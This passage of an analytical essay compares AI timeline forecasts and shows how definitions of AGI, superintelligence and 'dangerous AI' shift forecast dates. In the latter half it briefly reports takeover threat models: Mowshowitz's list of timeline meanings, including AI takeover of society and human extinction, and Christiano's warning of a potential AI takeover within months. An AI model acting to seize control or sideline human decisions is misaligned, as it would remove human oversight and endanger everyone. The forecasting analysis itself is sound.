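Forecasters who agree on every date in the middle column can still announce different years for "dangerous AI". Someone who goes by the median ability would say 2027, someone who looks for the first hazardous skill would say 2026, and someone who thinks a machine needs all five abilities would say 2031. Like the four positions on danger, these forecasters disagree about which abilities a machine needs to do serious harm, and better data on AI progress would not resolve that.

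With the speed-up, the date for all five abilities moves from 2031 to 2029, while the other two dates stay the same. The choice of rule then changes the forecast by three years instead of five. If AI research cut the remaining waits to a tenth, social judgment would arrive only about five months after AI research did. So the definition matters less to people who expect a fast feedback loop.

The median, like the totals in tests of AGI, depends on how the forecaster divides up the abilities. Splitting mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, all at expert level in 2025, would make seven abilities and move the median to 2026.

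Real forecasts are probabilities, so the rule for how many abilities must reach expert level can matter even when every ability has the same forecast. Suppose each of the five has a 50% chance of reaching expert level by 2030, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. The chance that at least three do is 50%, and the chance that all five do is 0.5⁵, or 3%. If a single underlying ability drove all five, so that they reached expert level together, all three figures would be 50%. Real abilities are probably in between, since models' benchmark scores tend to rise together but some skills have lagged far behind.

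### Tasks and occupations in the AI Impacts survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The researchers' answers to two of the questions gave forecast dates 69 years apart.

| What machines can do | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2027 | 2047 |
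| Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2037 | 2116 |

The dates are in the wrong order. If an occupation is a set of tasks, machines that were better at every task could also do every occupation, so the second row should have the earlier dates. Slow adoption by employers does not explain this well, because both questions were about what would be feasible.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. They suggest it may be an effect of the wording alone, or that researchers may not think of an occupation as simply a collection of tasks. Also, only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, which may have reminded researchers of difficulties that the words "every task" did not.

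The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because AI has progressed much faster than most of its respondents expected. But the gap still shows how unreliable intuitions about breadth can be. In the previous year's survey, the two 50% dates were 2060 and 2164, so a year of rapid progress moved them by 13 and 48 years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the date by more than either of those shifts.

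### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, avoids some of this vagueness by attaching concrete tests to its questions. In late July 2026, its users' median forecast for the first "weakly general" AI system was September 3, 2027. For the first "general" system, which has to pass harder tests, the median was November 8, 2030.

The weak question has four main tests. In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote that AI had already passed three of them, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with an easy form of the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd Schema Challenge (a test of language understanding), and GPT-4 with the SAT (an American college entrance exam). That left only a classic Atari game. The Decoder reported that a single system must have all the skills and be able to explain how it works, so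 strictly speaking, passes by three different models would not count.

The Atari test requires a system to explore all 24 rooms of the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. At the time of The Decoder's report, Metaculus users expected weak AGI in January 2026, and about a year earlier they had expected it in October 2042. January 2026 passed with the question still open and, if Mollick was right, only the Atari test left. The last test to be passed sets the date, as under the invented timetable's "all abilities" rule, whether or not that test has anything to do with what makes AI useful or dangerous.

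The criteria for Metaculus's full question, as reproduced on Longterm Wiki, include general robotic abilities and a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine. DeepMind's grid does not require physical skills for AGI, so a system could be a Competent or even an Expert AGI there and still fail Metaculus's criteria. If progress in robotics were slow, the 2030 date could move years later while AI became superb at hacking or AI research. The delay would matter to someone who wants to know when machines could replace factory workers, but it would be of very little use for judging the risk of cyberattacks.

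### What each late-2026 forecast is about

Some forecasts have no tests. *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its nine predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions each year, and he counted two of the previous ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. But Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that this prediction has no definition, so nobody can tell what would make it true.

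Lee contrasts it with a forecast from LEAP, a panel of experts and successful forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP counts a system as AGI if it outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. This definition specifies the share of tasks, which DeepMind's grid leaves open, and adds a cost limit. The panel's median date was 2050. The panelists answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026, before that summer and fall's advances in hacking and mathematics, so some of the difference from later forecasts may be due to their older evidence rather than LEAP's strict definition.

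*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Both milestones require very high performance, but TED-AI requires it across nearly all tasks rather than in one profession.

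Shane Legg distinguishes minimal AGI, full AGI and superintelligence, in ascending order. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, while "full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. In November 2026 Legg gave a provisional estimate of 65% for minimal AGI before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. This is higher than his earlier 50%, and if "by 2028" meant the end of that year, he has also brought the deadline forward by a year.

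Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a stricter standard. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that Hassabis defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and expects it within two to three years. To pass his proposed "Einstein Test", an AI system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to come up with general relativity.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Breadth required | Date or probability |
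|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | SAR | AI research | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | TED-AI | Virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg, November | Minimal AGI | Tasks most people typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October | AGI | The full range of human cognition | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Metaculus users, July | Weak AGI | Four main tests | Median September 2027 |
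| Metaculus users, July | Full AGI | Harder tests, including robotics | Median November 2030 |
| LEAP panel, spring | AGI | 90% of non-physical work | Median 2050 |
| Benaich, October | AGI | Undefined | 2027 |

(The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.)

On a comparable definition, Hassabis may be more optimistic than Legg about the pace of progress, although the table suggests the opposite if its middle columns are ignored. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, Legg's estimated gap of three to six years would put full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Hassabis expects a machine that can produce new theories by about 2029. But Legg estimated the gap well before his latest forecast and may have shortened it since.

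The Einstein Test also shows how a test can leave out the breadth that a definition requires. Hassabis defines AGI as a machine with the full range of human abilities, but a system could pass by excelling at physics even if it were hopeless at managing people. Passing would be strong evidence of depth in one field. A forecaster who used the test to date the arrival of a broad system would need separate evidence of its other abilities.

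TED-AI is far more demanding than minimal AGI, since any such system could easily do what most people can do. Yet the top of Lifland and colleagues' range for TED-AI, 65%, equals Legg's figure for minimal AGI. They put TED-AI so early because they expect a superhuman researcher to improve AI quickly, as in the last column of the invented timetable. The levels on Legg's longer scale are years apart, so confusing two of them would produce a much larger error.

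Some disagreements about dates remain even when forecasters define the event the same way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, uses the AI Futures Project's definition of SAR but disagrees with its forecast, and thinks the chance of one in 2027 is somewhat below 50%.

Mowshowitz also lists six things that people may mean when they discuss AI timelines: the development of a system with particular capabilities, an effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, the takeover of AI research by AI, a visible takeover of society, and everyone's death. Only the first is simply a level of ability. To date any of the others, a forecaster also needs assumptions about what people allow machines to do and how well they defend themselves. In November 2026, for example, the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a potential AI takeover within 6 to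 12 months. A grid could help describe the machine he has in mind, but dating the takeover would still require those assumptions.

### Changing the measure while keeping the event

The AI Futures Project has also changed how it measures progress toward a fixed milestone, the Automated Coder. This is an AI that a leading AI company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose. In spring 2026, project member Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

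The group originally based these dates on the length of coding task that AI can complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain why they became dissatisfied with this measure. It's unclear what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would be enough. People also disagree strongly about how quickly the trend should accelerate as computing power grows, and different answers give very different dates.

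They now prefer a measure called coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they subtract 1 and estimate how long the excess takes to double. For example, if uplift were 1.5 and the excess doubled every six months, the excess would grow from 0.5 to 4 in 18 months, and uplift would reach 5. They continue the trend until it reaches the uplift expected from an Automated Coder.

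This was a substantial change of method, but the timelines forecast in August were only slightly shorter. The definition of the milestone had stayed the same, and both the old and new measures were used to estimate when AI would reach it.

The much larger revision in November came from new evidence about speed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. It would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of such a large speed-up by November was below 4% under their most aggressive model. Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had put the chance of SAR arriving before 2029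 at 50%. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027.

They also estimated the date of SAR in several ways, which gives a rough idea of how much the choice of measure changes the forecast date for the same event.

| Method | Estimated date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7-times speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Continuing the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
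| Continuing the trend in AI's contribution to research per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
| Continuing the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Continuing the trend in how much AI speeds up staff, by their own account | Mid-2028 |

The estimates span about 16 months, far less than the decades between the forecast dates for the LEAP panel's definition of AGI and the AI Futures Project's. But the methods are not independent, because one team chose them and several rely on the same recent acceleration, so the estimates could all be wrong together.

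Uneven ability already affects one of these dates. Lifland and colleagues say their full model gives an earlier date than the simple trend partly because it usually starts from a higher level of "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments and ideas to pursue. In its median case, AI in September 2026 had the taste of a median human researcher. Models' near-chance results on *TASTE* would suggest a lower starting point and a later date. That test may not reflect the experiments that AI companies run, but it measures the skill that could delay SAR, which a single score for general capability would not.

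### DeepMind's single continuum

Genewein and colleagues seem to return to a ladder by placing machine intelligence on a single continuum, which they base on Legg and Hutter's formula. The essay *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, November 2026) keeps this approach. It begins with "the continuum of general intelligence", then covers the same four routes beyond AGI: larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination between agents, and AI that improves itself.

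They still partly rely on the grid, however. They use its Competent AGI cell to define AGI, and they exclude AlphaFold and AlphaGo from superintelligence because each is superhuman in only one domain. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, and accept that both models' abilities and AI progress may be jagged. The formula is there to justify the idea of a continuum, and they say they don't mean it literally.

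Genewein and colleagues' use of the grid's Competent cell is ambiguous in a way that could change a forecast date. They describe AGI as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks and as roughly as intelligent as one person, but the grid's standard is adults skilled at each task. An AI might draft contracts better than the median adult years before it matched the median lawyer.

Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard for superintelligence. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and do so at least ten times as fast. The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without that restriction, people could in principle match any machine by first building a superintelligence and then asking it for the answer. Fixing the year also stops the standard from rising as people get better tools, which would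 keep moving the forecast date later. They also considered defining a system as superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it makes no difference. They think this standard could be considerably higher, so it would probably give a later date.

Genewein and colleagues name two points on a continuum, AGI and ASI, and deliberately leave the wide space between them unlabelled. A system that matched experts across a broad set of tasks without exceeding them would fall in that space. Leaving it unlabelled is reasonable in a work about technical routes to superintelligence, but less helpful for forecasting when AI could become dangerous. A forecaster who gave dates only for "AGI" and "ASI" could skip Exceptional AGI, the level that DeepMind's own safety plan covers.

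The continuum does suit forecasts of computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. If the trend continued for three years, effective computing power would grow a thousandfold. But a forecaster can't use that figure alone to predict whether long-term planning will arrive before social judgment. The forecaster still has to estimate how each ability responds to more computing power, and the abilities that respond slowly will determine the date under any definition that requires all of them.

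A date for superintelligence also depends on whether the forecaster measures one copy of a model or all of them together. Genewein and colleagues allow a superintelligence to consist of millions of copies, and they cite a rough estimate that the number of copies companies can run may grow 25-fold each year. At that rate, a company with 1,000 copies would have 625,000 two years later, even if no copy had improved. Such a group might soon beat any human organization at searching software for flaws, because the copies can divide up the code, but it might gain much less on a problem that depends on one good idea. Even a forecast for the whole group would therefore need separate dates for different tasks, and Genewein and colleagues say that which kinds of task groups can do well is still an open research question.
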